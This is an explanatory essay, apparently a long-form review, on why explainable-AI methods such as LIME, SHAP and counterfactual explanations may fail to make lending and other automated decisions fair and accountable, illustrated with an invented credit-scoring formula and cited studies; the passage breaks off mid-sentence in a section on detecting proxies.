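# Why explainable AI can fail to make deployed systems fair and accountable

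## What explanations are meant to achieve, and an example loan decision

Explainable AI is a field of research and a set of software tools for giving people reasons for an AI model's outputs. It is needed because modern models are so large. A deep neural network combines thousands or billions of numbers to produce one result, and often even the engineers who built it cannot say which numbers decided a particular case. Organisations now use such models to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview or bail.

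Explanations began largely as a technical aid, but governments, companies and researchers now also expect them to help keep automated decisions fair and the organisations behind those decisions accountable. *Beyond XAI* (2023) cites a survey in which 26 of the 28 AI principles that dealt with explainability also dealt with fairness. But an explanation only provides information, so whether it makes a decision fairer depends on whether it is correct, who receives it and what that person can do next.

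### An invented lender

Real credit models rarely let an outsider compare an explanation with the truth. A small invented one does. A lender gives each applicant a score:

Score = 20 × monthly income in thousands of euros + 2 × years at current address − 30 if the postcode is on a flagged list

The lender approves anyone who scores 60 or more. One applicant earns 3,000 euros a month, has lived at the same address for five years and has a flagged postcode. The score is 60 + 10 − 30 = 40, so the lender refuses the loan.

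Every applicant belongs to one of two ethnic groups, A and B, but the formula does not include ethnic group. Group B makes up 20% of applicants, and 10% of group A's applicants and 60% of group B's have a flagged postcode. So out of every 100 applicants, 8 from group A and 12 from group B have one. Someone knowing only that an applicant's postcode is flagged could guess "group B" and be right 60% of the time, compared with 10% for an unflagged postcode.

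The lender is the deployer, meaning the organisation that uses a system to make decisions about people. Another company may have built the model.

### Kinds of explanation

The lender could show the applicant the formula. Some models can be read this way. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper on bank and insurance supervision, gives the example of a decision tree, a chain of if-then questions that a person can follow to the result. For models too complex to read, developers use post hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after the model has given its output.

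The most common post hoc explanation is probably feature attribution, which assigns each input a share of the influence on an output. An insurer might tell a customer that driving history accounted for 40% of the influence on their premium, vehicle type for 30% and location for 20%. The two best-known methods, LIME and SHAP, estimate these shares by changing or removing inputs and measuring how the output changes. A share is meaningful only relative to a baseline, the case or group the method uses for comparison.

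A counterfactual explanation states which change in the inputs would have changed the decision. The lender could write that an income of 4,000 euros would have been enough, since 80 + 10 − 30 = 60. It could also write that an unflagged postcode would have been enough, since that gives 70. Both statements are true, but they give quite different impressions of why the lender refused the loan.

Rules apply more broadly. *Rule-Based Explanations for Retrieval-Augmented LLM Systems* (2025) describes a rule as a set of conditions under which every matching input gets the same output. One rule could be that the lender always refuses applicants with a flagged postcode, an income of 3,000 euros or less and under 15 years at their address. If a neighbour met those conditions and got a loan, the rule would be false, so people can check it against cases other than their own.

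Finally, a language model can write out reasons for its own answer. This text, including any reasoning steps the model writes on the way to the answer, is called a rationale. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, places rationales in a wider class of natural-language explanations, which may be produced with the prediction or after it. A rationale may read much like a letter from a loan officer, but reading well does not make it faithful. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what actually drives the model's output.

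All of these can describe a single decision (a local explanation), and some can describe the model as a whole (a global explanation). Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that customers mostly need local explanations, while developers, validators and regulators need global ones. The refused applicant may well care about both, because even a perfectly accurate explanation of one refusal does not show how the lender treats group B.

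### What "fair" could mean

The most obvious kind of unfairness is direct use of a protected attribute, a characteristic such as sex or race for which the law restricts differential treatment. The lender's formula doesn't use ethnicity directly, but it does use a proxy, the postcode, which is not itself protected but is correlated with a protected attribute. Deleting the protected attribute from the data does little about proxies, and Deck, Schomäcker and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping the Potential of Explainable AI for Fairness Along the AI Lifecycle*, report that most computer scientists have moved on to comparing outcomes between groups.

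Demographic parity is the simplest such comparison. It requires equal rates of favourable decisions:

P(approved | group A) = P(approved | group B)

Among applicants with the same income and years at the address as the refused applicant, those with an unflagged postcode score 70 and get the loan, while those with a flagged postcode score 40 and are refused. If flagged postcodes are as common among these applicants as in their groups overall, the lender approves 90% of these applicants in group A and 40% in group B.

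Equal error rates, which Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, define under the name "equalized odds", bring in what would really have happened:

P(approved | group A, would repay) = P(approved | group B, would repay)

The same equality must hold among people who would default. This is hard to test in lending because a lender does not find out whether the people it refused would have repaid.

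The definitions of fairness also conflict. Suppose 80% of one group would repay and 60% of another. A model that made no mistakes would have an error rate of zero for both groups but would approve 80% of one and 60% of the other. Popoola and Sheppard explain that, in general, when groups' underlying rates differ, a model cannot satisfy demographic parity, equal error rates and calibration (risk scores that mean the same in every group) all at once.

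American courts use a tool called COMPAS to predict reoffending. Its developer, Northpointe, had tested it for predictive parity, which means that a "high risk" label is right equally often in each group. Journalists at ProPublica tested its error rates and found that Black defendants fared worse. According to Deck, Schomäcker and colleagues, COMPAS met Northpointe's standard but failed ProPublica's. Explaining how COMPAS weighs its inputs would not have settled which standard the courts should care about.

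### What "accountable" means

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), an article about European Union governance, Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, an audit office, a parliament or a journalist. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can question the actor and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. An outsider can check whether these conditions are met, which is harder with the broader sense of "accountable" that people often use as a compliment, meaning roughly open or well run.

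Scholars have disagreed about whether the definition of accountability should include consequences, and some require only reporting and debate. Bovens includes consequences because an actor who cannot face any is only providing information. These consequences can be informal. Many ombudsmen obtain redress although they cannot punish anyone, and bad publicity can end a career. Publishing information alone is not accountability, however, because there may be no one in particular scrutinising it.

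In the loan case the actor is the lender, because a scoring formula cannot be punished. For auditing purposes, Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Norm*, propose treating the AI system as a "proxy actor" and its written rationale as the account to be judged. They acknowledge the doubts about faithfulness but reply that a forum judges the explanation put before it, not the system's unobserved internal process. That seems a fair description of many hearings, but it makes accountability depend heavily on the forum's power to ask questions, because a forum that only reads the account could approve a false one.

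### The case for explanations

The optimistic case for explainable AI is serious because outcome statistics can miss differences in how a model treats groups. Popoola and Sheppard imagine two loan applicants who are identical except for their group. The model approves both, but it penalises one more heavily for debt and rewards the other more generously for income. Approval rates would not reveal this difference, but a developer who examined the attributions might notice it.

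Something like this has reportedly happened in practice. *Explainable AI is Responsible AI* (2023) describes research on models that predicted reoffending among juveniles, in which LIME showed that the models relied largely on static variables, facts about a young person that do not change. The explanations exposed the bias and gave the researchers a starting point for reducing it. This is one case, but it illustrates well what developers hope explanations will do.

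After deployment, explanations are meant to help other people. A loan officer who sees the reasons for a score could spot one that makes no sense and overrule the score. Deck, Schomäcker and colleagues quote three aims for the person affected from earlier work by Wachter and others: to understand the decision, to have grounds to contest it, and to know what to change to get a better result. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, financial supervisors want explanations so that they can judge whether a model's outputs are appropriate and hold the firm to account.

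Courts and other reviewers are the main concern of Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, a group of lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists. They argue that an explanation should answer at least one of three questions:

- What were the main factors in the decision?
- Would changing a certain factor have changed it?
- Why did two similar-looking cases come out differently, or two different ones the same?

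Each is useful in a dispute. A bank may properly consider income, for instance, but if it gives income different weight in apparently similar cases, something may be wrong. The group also points out that people are notoriously inaccurate when they explain their own decisions, and recommends holding AI systems, for now, to a standard similar to the one people face. This is perhaps the best reply to anyone who dismisses machine explanations as imperfect, because loan officers' explanations are imperfect too.

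### What researchers have claimed

Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI*, went through the research literature to see what it promised. They began with 1,003 records, narrowed these to 122 articles and followed citations until they had 175. The claims in them fell into seven types. Explanations would:

- help achieve fairness, of no specified kind
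- let people report whether a model meets a formal fairness criterion
- let them find the sources of unfairness
- let them reduce it
- inform human judgements about fairness
- make people see a system as fairer
- let people build their own ideas of fairness into decisions

The survey criticizes many of these claims as vague and simplistic. Explanation is neither necessary for fairness nor enough to guarantee it, though some articles present it as one or the other. Anyone with the decisions and the group labels can check demographic parity without an explanation, and a model can be entirely open to inspection and still treat people unfairly.

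Many claims also lack a moral argument. Articles count any reliance on a protected attribute as unfair without saying why, although using the attribute sometimes improves a model's performance for disadvantaged groups. Articles that promise explanations will make people see a system as fairer seldom explain why that would be good if the system is unfair.

The last complaint is that claims about the methods overstate what they can do. An attribution can indicate how far a model relies on a protected attribute, but it is much less clear how that helps someone who wants equal outcomes. The lender's formula gives ethnicity no weight and still produces the gap between 90% and 40%.

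The survey categorizes what researchers wrote and does not measure how often explanations made decisions fairer. Its search ended in September 2022, before most of the work on language models' rationales. The complaints still apply equally to newer kinds of explanation, because they are about whether having an explanation leads to a benefit.

### Six conditions

According to the survey, Watson and Floridi propose that a fair explanation should be accurate, simple and relevant. They also show formally that even an accurate explanation can mislead if the recipient cannot understand it or gains nothing from it. Their criteria cover the explanation and how well it suits its reader, but accountability also depends on what happens after the explanation is given. The work above suggests six conditions, and a claimed benefit for fairness or accountability is in doubt if any one of them fails.

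1. The explanation is true. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) warns that where the party explaining a model and the party receiving the explanation have different interests, there is room for deliberately misleading explanations. A lender that would rather not receive complaints is in that position.

2. It bears on the question. A true statement about income does not tell the applicant whether the lender disadvantages group B. Some questions may be out of reach altogether: *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* (2025) accepts that explanations can in principle help uncover direct discrimination, but holds that they cannot address matters such as who framed the problem, where the data came from and who holds power.

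3. It reaches the right person. Who that is depends on the benefit. Brookings' *Explainability won't save AI* cites a 2020 study of 20 organisations in which most explanations went to the organisations' own engineers, as a check on whether the model was working sensibly. That may serve debugging perfectly well, but it does nothing for a refused applicant.

4. The person understands it. Reading an attribution properly can take considerable knowledge of the field, and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* cautions that without it the explanation may mean nothing to a lay reader. For bank customers, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues think a counterfactual may work better.

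5. The person can act on it. Doshi-Velez and colleagues observe that society generally demands explanations only where someone can use them; a casino has no reason to ask a winning gambler to explain a bet. The refused applicant has two possible uses. Recourse means changing one's own circumstances to get a better decision next time, for example by earning more. Contesting means showing that the decision already made was wrong and having the lender reverse it.

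6. Failure to act has consequences. An engineer at the lender may see the 30-point postcode penalty, understand exactly whom it hits and report it to a manager who does nothing. If no court, regulator, customer or newspaper can make that choice costly, the lender can keep the penalty and go on explaining it accurately to everyone it refuses.

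## Checking whether an explanation is true, and who chose it

A bank that uses a complex model usually has no readable formula to check an explanation against, so how far it can trust a feature attribution depends largely on how the method calculates it.

### How LIME works

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME to explain single outputs of any model. The idea is that a model which is complicated overall may still behave simply around one case, much as a short stretch of a curve looks straight. LIME has five steps:

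1. It describes the case in terms a person can follow, such as which words a text contains.
2. It makes many altered copies, for example by removing words at random.
3. It runs the model on every copy and records the output.
4. It gives more weight to copies that are closer to the original.
5. It fits a simple model, usually a weighted sum of a few inputs, to the recorded outputs.

The weights in that sum are the explanation. In the last step LIME looks for the simple model g that makes this total as small as possible:

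Sum over all copies z of: closeness(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

Here f(z) is the complex model's output for a copy z, and g(z) is the simple model's output. Closeness is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the copy's distance from the original case and σ is a width that someone has to choose.

LIME can catch mistakes that a classifier's accuracy doesn't reveal. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to sort newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism", and it correctly sorted 94% of the posts they had held back for testing. LIME then showed that it relied on words like "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

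But "around one case" has no fixed meaning. Suppose the lender applies LIME to its yes-or-no decision, using copies of the refused applicant with incomes within 500 euros of the original and time at the address within two years of it. The lender would refuse every copy with a flagged postcode, because the best of them scores 70 + 14 − 30 = 54, and approve almost every copy without one. The postcode would therefore look like nearly the whole reason for the refusal. If the copies' incomes ranged up to 6,000 euros, some copies with flagged postcodes would also get loans, and LIME's explanation would give income more weight.

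Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if a model is highly irregular even close to the case, there may be no faithful weighted sum. They suggest measuring how well the simple model fits the copies and showing users the result. A lender that supplies a LIME explanation without this figure is omitting something it could easily calculate. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) adds that fitting the simple model is itself uncertain, so even weights that look precise deserve some caution.

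### How SHAP works

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based SHAP on Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among the players who earned it. In SHAP the inputs take the place of the players. The method starts from the output one would expect without knowing anything about the applicant. It then adds the applicant's inputs one at a time and records how much the expected output changes at each step. The change can depend on which inputs came earlier, so SHAP averages over every possible order. The share of input i is:

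φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i. There are n inputs, and v(S) is the expected output when only the inputs in S are known. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

Suppose the lender changed its rule so that a flagged postcode lowered the score by 30 points only for people with under ten years at their address. It compares the refused applicant with someone who has an unflagged postcode and 12 years at the address. Apart from the usual two points per year, switching to the applicant's postcode first changes nothing, and then switching to the applicant's years lowers the score by 30 points. If the years are switched first, switching the postcode lowers the score by 30 points. SHAP averages the two orders and gives each input −15, although neither change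 alone would have triggered the 30-point deduction.

Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that explain an output as a sum of shares, only one has three desirable properties. The shares add up to the model's output, an absent input gets zero, and an input's share never falls when a change to the model makes that input contribute more. The proof takes v(S) as given, but v(S) can be calculated in more than one way, so the proof doesn't make SHAP the single correct answer.

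Most models cannot run with inputs missing, so the software has to fill the gaps. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the average output among cases that share the known inputs. This average is hard to compute, so they also describe a shortcut that assumes the inputs are independent and fills the gaps with other people's values, even if the combination is unrealistic. The software might then test a person with a very low income who lives on the most expensive street in town.

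The two versions can even differ on whether an input matters. Suppose the refused applicant belongs to group B, the explanation software receives ethnic group as an extra input, and neither income nor years at the address is related to postcode or group. The shortcut gives ethnic group 0 and the postcode −24. Under the original definition, learning that someone belongs to group B lowers their expected score by 12 points, because 60% of group B have a flagged postcode, compared with 20% of all applicants. Averaging over the possible orders then gives ethnic group −6 and the postcode −18.

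Both answers are exact under their own definitions. The shortcut describes which inputs the formula uses, while the original definition describes what each input reveals about the likely score. An applicant who received the second answer would reasonably but wrongly conclude that the lender's formula used ethnicity.

### What an exact total leaves out

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for SHAP and similar methods, a feature's attribution does not in general predict what would happen if that feature changed. For example, a negative share for income does not necessarily mean that a higher income would help, though people often read it that way.

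Suppose a model scores people on income alone, gives 40 to anyone earning 3,000 euros, and averages 80 across all applicants. For an applicant earning 3,000 euros, SHAP assigns income a value of −40. A raise of 200 euros could lift the score to 44 in one version of this model and lower it to 36 in another. As long as the average stays at 80, the value is −40 in both versions, so the applicant cannot tell from it whether a raise would help.

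The general theorem covers methods with two properties. Completeness means that the shares add up to the gap between the output and the average baseline output. Linearity means that if a model merely adds up separate effects, each input gets the share it would get on its own. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up a model's slopes along a path from the baseline to the case. Suppose someone uses the shares from such a method to answer a yes-or-no question about how the model behaves near the case. Whatever rule they use, the theorem gives:

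true negative rate ≤ 1 − true positive rate

Tossing a coin reaches equality, so the shares are not guaranteed to do better than guessing. The proof is similar to the income example. One can keep the model's behaviour near the case fixed and change it further away to give the share any value.

This is a worst-case result, and it requires a family of models about as flexible as neural networks. It does not cover the lender's formula, which is a weighted sum. Anyone who knows the baseline can usually calculate a weight in such a formula from the share. For example, a share of −10 for an income 500 euros below the baseline implies a weight of 20 points per 1,000 euros.

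Bilodeau and colleagues also tested whether attribution methods do better on ordinary networks than in the worst case. They trained ten networks on each of five tabular datasets, including one on credit approvals, and three image datasets. For 20 test cases, they moved one input at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded each network's output. They then checked how well the attributions predicted whether raising the input helped and whether the network was unusually sensitive to it. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing in almost every test. LIME and two methods based on slopes sometimes did much better on tables, but on images no method clearly beat guessing.

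The experiments are dated, and the networks were small even for 2022. But the theorem does not depend on size, and it applies to any larger model that is at least as flexible. It also does not rule out using an attribution, such as a share of −10, to describe how the applicant differs from the baseline, as long as nobody treats it as advice.

To find out what would happen if an input changed, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the input and running the model again. In one of their calculations, about 20,000 runs are enough to test whether a model responds to any of ten inputs, with no false alarms and over 90% of real effects found. The calculation assumes a limit on how steeply the output can change. In the lender's case, a single run with an unflagged postcode is enough to show whether the postcode made the difference, but the applicant cannot run the lender's model.

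### When methods disagree

If every explanation method recovered the same underlying reasons, their explanations would mostly match. To investigate how often they do, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) first interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Twenty-two almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

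The data scientists looked at which inputs ranked highest, in what order, and in which direction each affected the prediction. They mostly did not compare the raw numbers, because LIME and SHAP use different scales. Krishna and colleagues turned these comparisons into measures. Feature agreement, for example, is the fraction of top inputs that two explanations share. If each lists five inputs and three appear on both lists, feature agreement is 0.6. Rank agreement counts only the shared inputs that are in the same position on both lists.

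They then compared six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on four datasets:

- On data about 4,937 defendants scored by COMPAS, with only seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for some defendants, meaning that they tended to rank the inputs in opposite orders.
- On German credit data, with 20 inputs, disagreement was generally stronger.
- On news articles, most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1 for the top 11 words.
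- On images, LIME and SHAP agreed closely when both worked with patches of the picture, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Two methods that worked with single pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of explanations to about 25 researchers and practitioners and asked which they would rely on when the two disagreed. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

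Two explanation methods can disagree without either being wrong. LIME and SHAP, for example, measure somewhat different things, so they may both be correct. If one is wrong, the disagreement doesn't show which. Agreement doesn't prove that an explanation is correct either. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more, and lets the developer control how much. That could spare users some confusion, but it makes agreement weaker evidence for an auditor, because the developer trained the model to produce it.

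### Better explanations for some groups than others

An explanation method that works well on average may still work badly for one group. In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) measured this using fidelity, which is how closely the simple model used as an explanation reproduces the complex model's answers. They tested LIME, SHAP and two methods that imitate a whole model at once, using data on income, law students' bar exams, deaths in intensive care and reoffending.

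The largest gap came from LIME explanations of a neural network that predicted bar exam results. For one racial group, the explanations matched the network 21.4 percentage points less often than they did for students overall. On the income data, the gap between men and women was 20.6 points. LIME's gaps in accuracy were much smaller on the medical and reoffending data, at 2.4 points or less. The methods that imitate a whole model had gaps of up to 13.5 points from the average.

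SHAP had no gap when it used every input, because its shares have to add up to the model's output. It therefore reproduces the model's answer for everyone, but this does not guarantee that the reasons it gives are right. When Balagopalan and colleagues used fewer inputs, as developers often do to keep explanations short, SHAP had gaps too.

It is also hard to predict which group will get the worst explanations. Popoola and Sheppard cite earlier research in which explanation quality was systematically lower for minorities, but Balagopalan and colleagues found that the group with the worst explanations was not always the minority. They narrowed the gaps between groups for neural networks on three of the four datasets by training LIME's simple models to do better on difficult cases. Rebalancing the groups in the training data, which they tried with decision trees, mostly did not help.

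To estimate the practical harm, Balagopalan and colleagues simulated a law school admissions officer who sees a model's prediction and an explanation of it. With 60,000 applicants, unequal explanations alone led to more than 200 wrong decisions. But the figures for how people respond to explanations came from studies of a different task, so the simulation illustrates a possible harm rather than forecasting one. There is a stronger case that developers who report fidelity should report it for each group, partly because unequal errors can also distort comparisons of approval rates based on the simple model.

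### Choosing the baseline

Even a faithful method leaves choices to whoever runs it, and the baseline is perhaps the easiest to overlook. Lundberg and Lee show that for a model that is a weighted sum of independent inputs, each input's SHAP share is its weight multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the baseline group's average.

Suppose that all the lender's applicants earn 3,500 euros a month on average, have lived at their address for eight years and have a flagged postcode in 20% of cases. Their average score is 70 + 16 − 6 = 80. The refused applicant's shares are:

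- income: 20 × (3 − 3.5) = −10
- years at address: 2 × (5 − 8) = −6
- postcode: −30 × (1 − 0.2) = −24

The lender could instead compare the applicant with approved applicants in the same postcode, who earn 4,500 euros on average and have lived at their address for ten years. Their average score is also 80 (90 + 20 − 30), but the shares are quite different. Or the lender could compare the applicant with an imaginary person who differs only in postcode.

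| Baseline | Baseline score | Income | Years at address | Postcode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 80 | −10 | −6 | −24 |
| Approved applicants in the same postcode | 80 | −30 | −10 | 0 |
| Same applicant, unflagged postcode | 70 | 0 | 0 | −30 |

The figures in each row add up exactly to the gap between the baseline score and the applicant's 40. But the main reason for the refusal is the postcode in the first row and income in the second. The postcode penalty cancels out in the second row because everyone in that comparison has a flagged postcode.

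The lender could easily defend the second row. Comparing people with successful neighbours is a natural way to show them what to improve, and anyone investigating a complaint would find no mistake in the arithmetic. To challenge it, the applicant would have to know that a baseline exists, ask which one the lender used and get the shares recalculated with another.

This discretion is fairly harmless when everyone wants the same thing. An engineer looking for faults can try all three baselines and learn something from each. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) call such situations cooperative, and call a situation adversarial when the two sides' interests conflict, as the lender's and the refused applicant's do. The lender then has a reason to prefer whichever explanation is hardest to contest.

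According to Bordt and colleagues, a provider can influence the result in four ways: through the explanation method, its settings, the exact shape of the model's decision boundary and the reference data. To show the effect of the method, they applied four methods to the same person, using the same model and data. One version of SHAP gave a large share to the first of 12 inputs, while a method based on counterfactuals ranked the ninth highest.

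They also argue that there is generally no single "true internal reason" for a complicated model's output, only various reasonable ways of summarising it. We expect a witness in court to tell the truth because there is a truth to tell, but a provider can choose the most convenient of these summaries without lying.

Bordt and colleagues conclude that post hoc explanations are unsuitable for adversarial situations. They argue that companies have the incentive and opportunity to choose explanations that suit them, but they do not measure how often real companies do so. Even an honest lender has to pick a baseline, and the refused applicant cannot tell whether the lender picked it because it was convenient.

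Popoola and Sheppard describe research showing that developers can rig a model so that its explanations hide discrimination. In their 2026 survey, they argue that post hoc methods can never certify that a model reasons in the same way about different groups, because data on its past behaviour cannot settle the question without assumptions about cause and effect.

### Cherry-picked counterfactuals

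Counterfactual explanations don't need an average baseline, but a single refusal usually has several true counterfactual explanations. The refused applicant would have been accepted with an income of 4,000 euros, an unflagged postcode, or 15 years at the same address. Only the postcode explanation would alert the applicant to the penalty.

*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) defines when such a choice counts as cherry-picking. A provider cherry-picks if it gives a person any counterfactual other than the one that ranks highest on the provider's criterion, such as the fewest changes. The ranking includes every counterfactual that the provider's models and methods could produce for that person.

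The definition is clear, but it depends on a criterion that the provider controls. The lender's three counterfactuals each change one input, so under "fewest changes" they tie and the lender can send any of them. Under "smallest change", the result largely depends on how the inputs are scaled. If incomes range from 1,000 to 11,000 euros, an extra 1,000 euros is a tenth of the range, while switching from a flagged to an unflagged postcode is the whole range, so the income change counts as much smaller. Both criteria sound reasonable, and a lender could look at the options first and announce the criterion afterwards. Hinns and colleagues call this kind of selective disclosure "omittance".

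An auditor's access determines what they can detect. With full access, the auditor has the model, the code, the stated criterion for choosing counterfactuals, and the random seeds (the numbers that fix a program's random choices). Hinns and colleagues tested this on income data with an imaginary provider that avoided any counterfactual involving sex, relationship or marital status. When the stated criterion was the smallest change, the auditor could see within ten cases that the provider had not always given the best counterfactual. When it was the fewest changes, the auditor found no evidence of this in the first ten cases, but found it in eight of the first 100.

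If an auditor has only partial access, for instance without the seeds, ordinary randomness can hide the selection. Hinns and colleagues made 100 comparisons, each averaged over 500 people, between runs that avoided the sensitive inputs and runs that did not. In 25 of them, the runs that avoided those inputs needed fewer changes. In those cases, an auditor looking only at quality scores would have preferred the explanations that concealed the sensitive inputs.

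An auditor who sees only the explanations can hardly ever detect cherry-picking unless the provider claims to use a very simple model. For example, a plain weighted sum can't make a higher income help men and hurt women, so if the provider claims to use one, explanations that imply both would contradict that claim.

An auditor can show cherry-picking by finding one better counterfactual, but ruling it out means checking every counterfactual the system could have produced. Even an auditor who reproduces the provider's result exactly cannot know what else the provider tried and discarded. Hinns and colleagues therefore place more trust in rules made beforehand, such as seeds declared in advance and a common standard for each industry that fixes the methods and the criterion.

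Their experiments used one dataset and one family of counterfactual methods, so the detection rates may not carry over to other systems. Their definition does not separate ill-intentioned choices from helpful ones. A considerate provider might not tell a woman that the bank would have approved her as a man, because she can't use that as advice, but it would also be the best evidence she could have for a complaint. An auditor could get around this by asking for the counterfactuals that change a protected attribute or a suspected proxy, regardless of which ones the provider chose to send to customers.

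### Would readable models be enough?

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that where decisions seriously affect people's lives, developers should build models that people can read instead of explaining black boxes afterwards. According to Rudin, a post hoc explanation cannot be completely faithful, because then it would equal the model and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in 10% of cases, and users do not know which cases those are.

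It is also not enough for an explanation to match the model's outputs. A model might predict reoffending from age and criminal history without using race. Because race is correlated with both, someone could build a fairly accurate imitation that uses race, and then wrongly conclude that the original model's predictions depend on it. Rudin suspects that ProPublica made this mistake in its analysis of COMPAS, and prefers to call such imitations "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations.

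Rudin argues that for tables of meaningful facts about people or things, the difference in accuracy between readable and complex models is often negligible. The usual objection to readable models is that they are less accurate. Lundberg and Lee, for example, assume that complex models often achieve the highest accuracy on large modern datasets. But on data from Broward County in Florida, three if-then rules using age, sex and past offences were about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1%, and being able to understand the results and correct the data brought much larger gains.

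This evidence is quite strong for the kind of data a lender uses. It is weaker for images and text, although Rudin reports some success in building readable parts into image models without losing accuracy. Few of these examples apply to decisions made with language models, whose written explanations raise separate problems.

Rudin suggests two rules. The stricter would ban a black box for certain high-stakes decisions whenever a readable model performs equally well. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates this rule with the burden of proof on the deployer, and predicts that black boxes would then rarely, if ever, make such decisions. The milder rule would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate readable alternatives are. This seems a modest request, and it would at least force them to try building a readable model. Rudin concedes that readable models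 can take more expertise and computing to build, and that companies that charge for each prediction may lose their profits if the model is simple enough to copy.

The invented lender already has a readable model, so it makes a good test of the proposal. If it publishes the formula, nobody needs LIME or SHAP to find out what the model does, and it no longer matters whether the two methods agree. Both ethnic groups get the same account of the model, and that account is exact. Applicants can check any counterfactual the lender gives them and work out others it didn't mention.

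Most of this benefit is lost if the lender keeps the formula secret and sends a letter listing the "main reasons". The three baselines and three counterfactuals in the table all used this same readable formula, so publishing a formula matters about as much as making it readable. For example, according to Rudin, the documentation for COMPAS suggests that people could read the model if it were not a trade secret.

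Even a published formula, however, would not show whom the postcode penalty affects.

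## Checking whether an explanation could reveal discrimination and guide a repair

To find out whom the penalty affects, someone has to count the lender's decisions. Suppose the lender approves 80% of applicants with an unflagged postcode and 40% of those with a flagged one, regardless of ethnic group. Because 10% of group A's applicants and 60% of group B's have a flagged postcode, the approval rates are:

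Group A: 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 40% = 76%

Group B: 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 40% = 56%

Group B's rate divided by group A's is 0.74. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) explains that lenders calculate this "adverse impact ratio" to check for disparate impact, the legal theory under which a neutral rule can be unlawful because it affects groups unequally.

Nobody could work out this ratio from one refusal letter, or even from all of them. Out of every 1,000 applicants, the lender refuses 192 of the 800 in group A and 88 of the 200 in group B. Someone who collected all 280 letters and knew every recipient's ethnic group would find that more than two thirds went to group A. To see the gap, they would also need to count the people who got loans.

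### Getting data on groups

The check therefore needs every applicant's decision and ethnic group, but deployers often have no record of ethnicity. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) explains that European data protection law restricts the collection of data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation, though not on age or gender. The EU's AI Act may make an exception for data strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, but in May 2025 it was still unclear how the two laws fitted together. Public bodies, unlike private companies, can sometimes get totals for each group from a national statistics office.

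American lenders usually estimate race instead, often from surnames and addresses. Sharma warns that these estimates blur the differences between groups, so an input that strongly reveals group membership can seem to reveal less than it does.

Without group data, even simple rules can do harm for years. From 2012 to 2023, the Dutch agency that pays student grants used a risk score on more than 350,000 students to help check whether they were entitled to their grants. The score was higher for students who were younger, were in vocational education or lived near their parents. These three rules were easy to understand, but they disadvantaged students with a non-European migration background, and this went unnoticed for over ten years. In 2024 the government apologised and announced 61 million euros in compensation.

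Holstege and colleagues used this case to test a way to look for bias without group data. Their software repeatedly splits people into clusters to find those that the score labels "high risk" unusually often. The worst-affected cluster had more students who were in vocational education and lived close to their parents, and national statistics on students' origins confirmed that the cluster matched the disadvantaged group. Without those statistics, the agency would have had reason to investigate the cluster but no proof of who was in it.

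### Attributes that get no share

A SHAP share of zero for ethnic group does not guarantee demographic parity, as the lender's formula shows. In their survey, Deck and colleagues found research that treats a low share for a protected attribute as such a guarantee. A low share is not necessary for parity either, because when groups have different average scores, a model may have to use group membership to approve both at the same rate.

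Popoola and Sheppard use the term "correlation laundering" for cases where proxies receive the share of an explanation that would otherwise go to a protected attribute. The explanation then contains only neutral-looking inputs, such as the refused applicant's postcode.

A written summary can make this even more reassuring. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) examined texts that language models wrote to describe SHAP results and found that they rarely mentioned protected attributes. Outside one dataset about students, 45 of the 46 mentions were assurances that the predictive model had not used the attribute. The lender could truthfully include the same assurance in every letter it sends to group B.

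Finding a proxy takes a different calculation. Sharma proposes looking for any value of an input that is much more common inside a group than outside it. For flagged postcodes the ratio is:

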